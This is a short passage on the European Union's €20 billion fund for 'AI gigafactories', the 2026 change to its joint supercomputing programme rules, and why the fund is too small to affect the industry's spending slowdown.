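The European Union has proposed a more direct contribution, a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission announced the fund in February 2025, and in January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing programme so that it could support these sites. The fund is worth about $23 billion, less than the price of a single one-gigawatt site. It could give European researchers and companies access to large clusters, but it is far too small to affect when the industry's spending growth slows.
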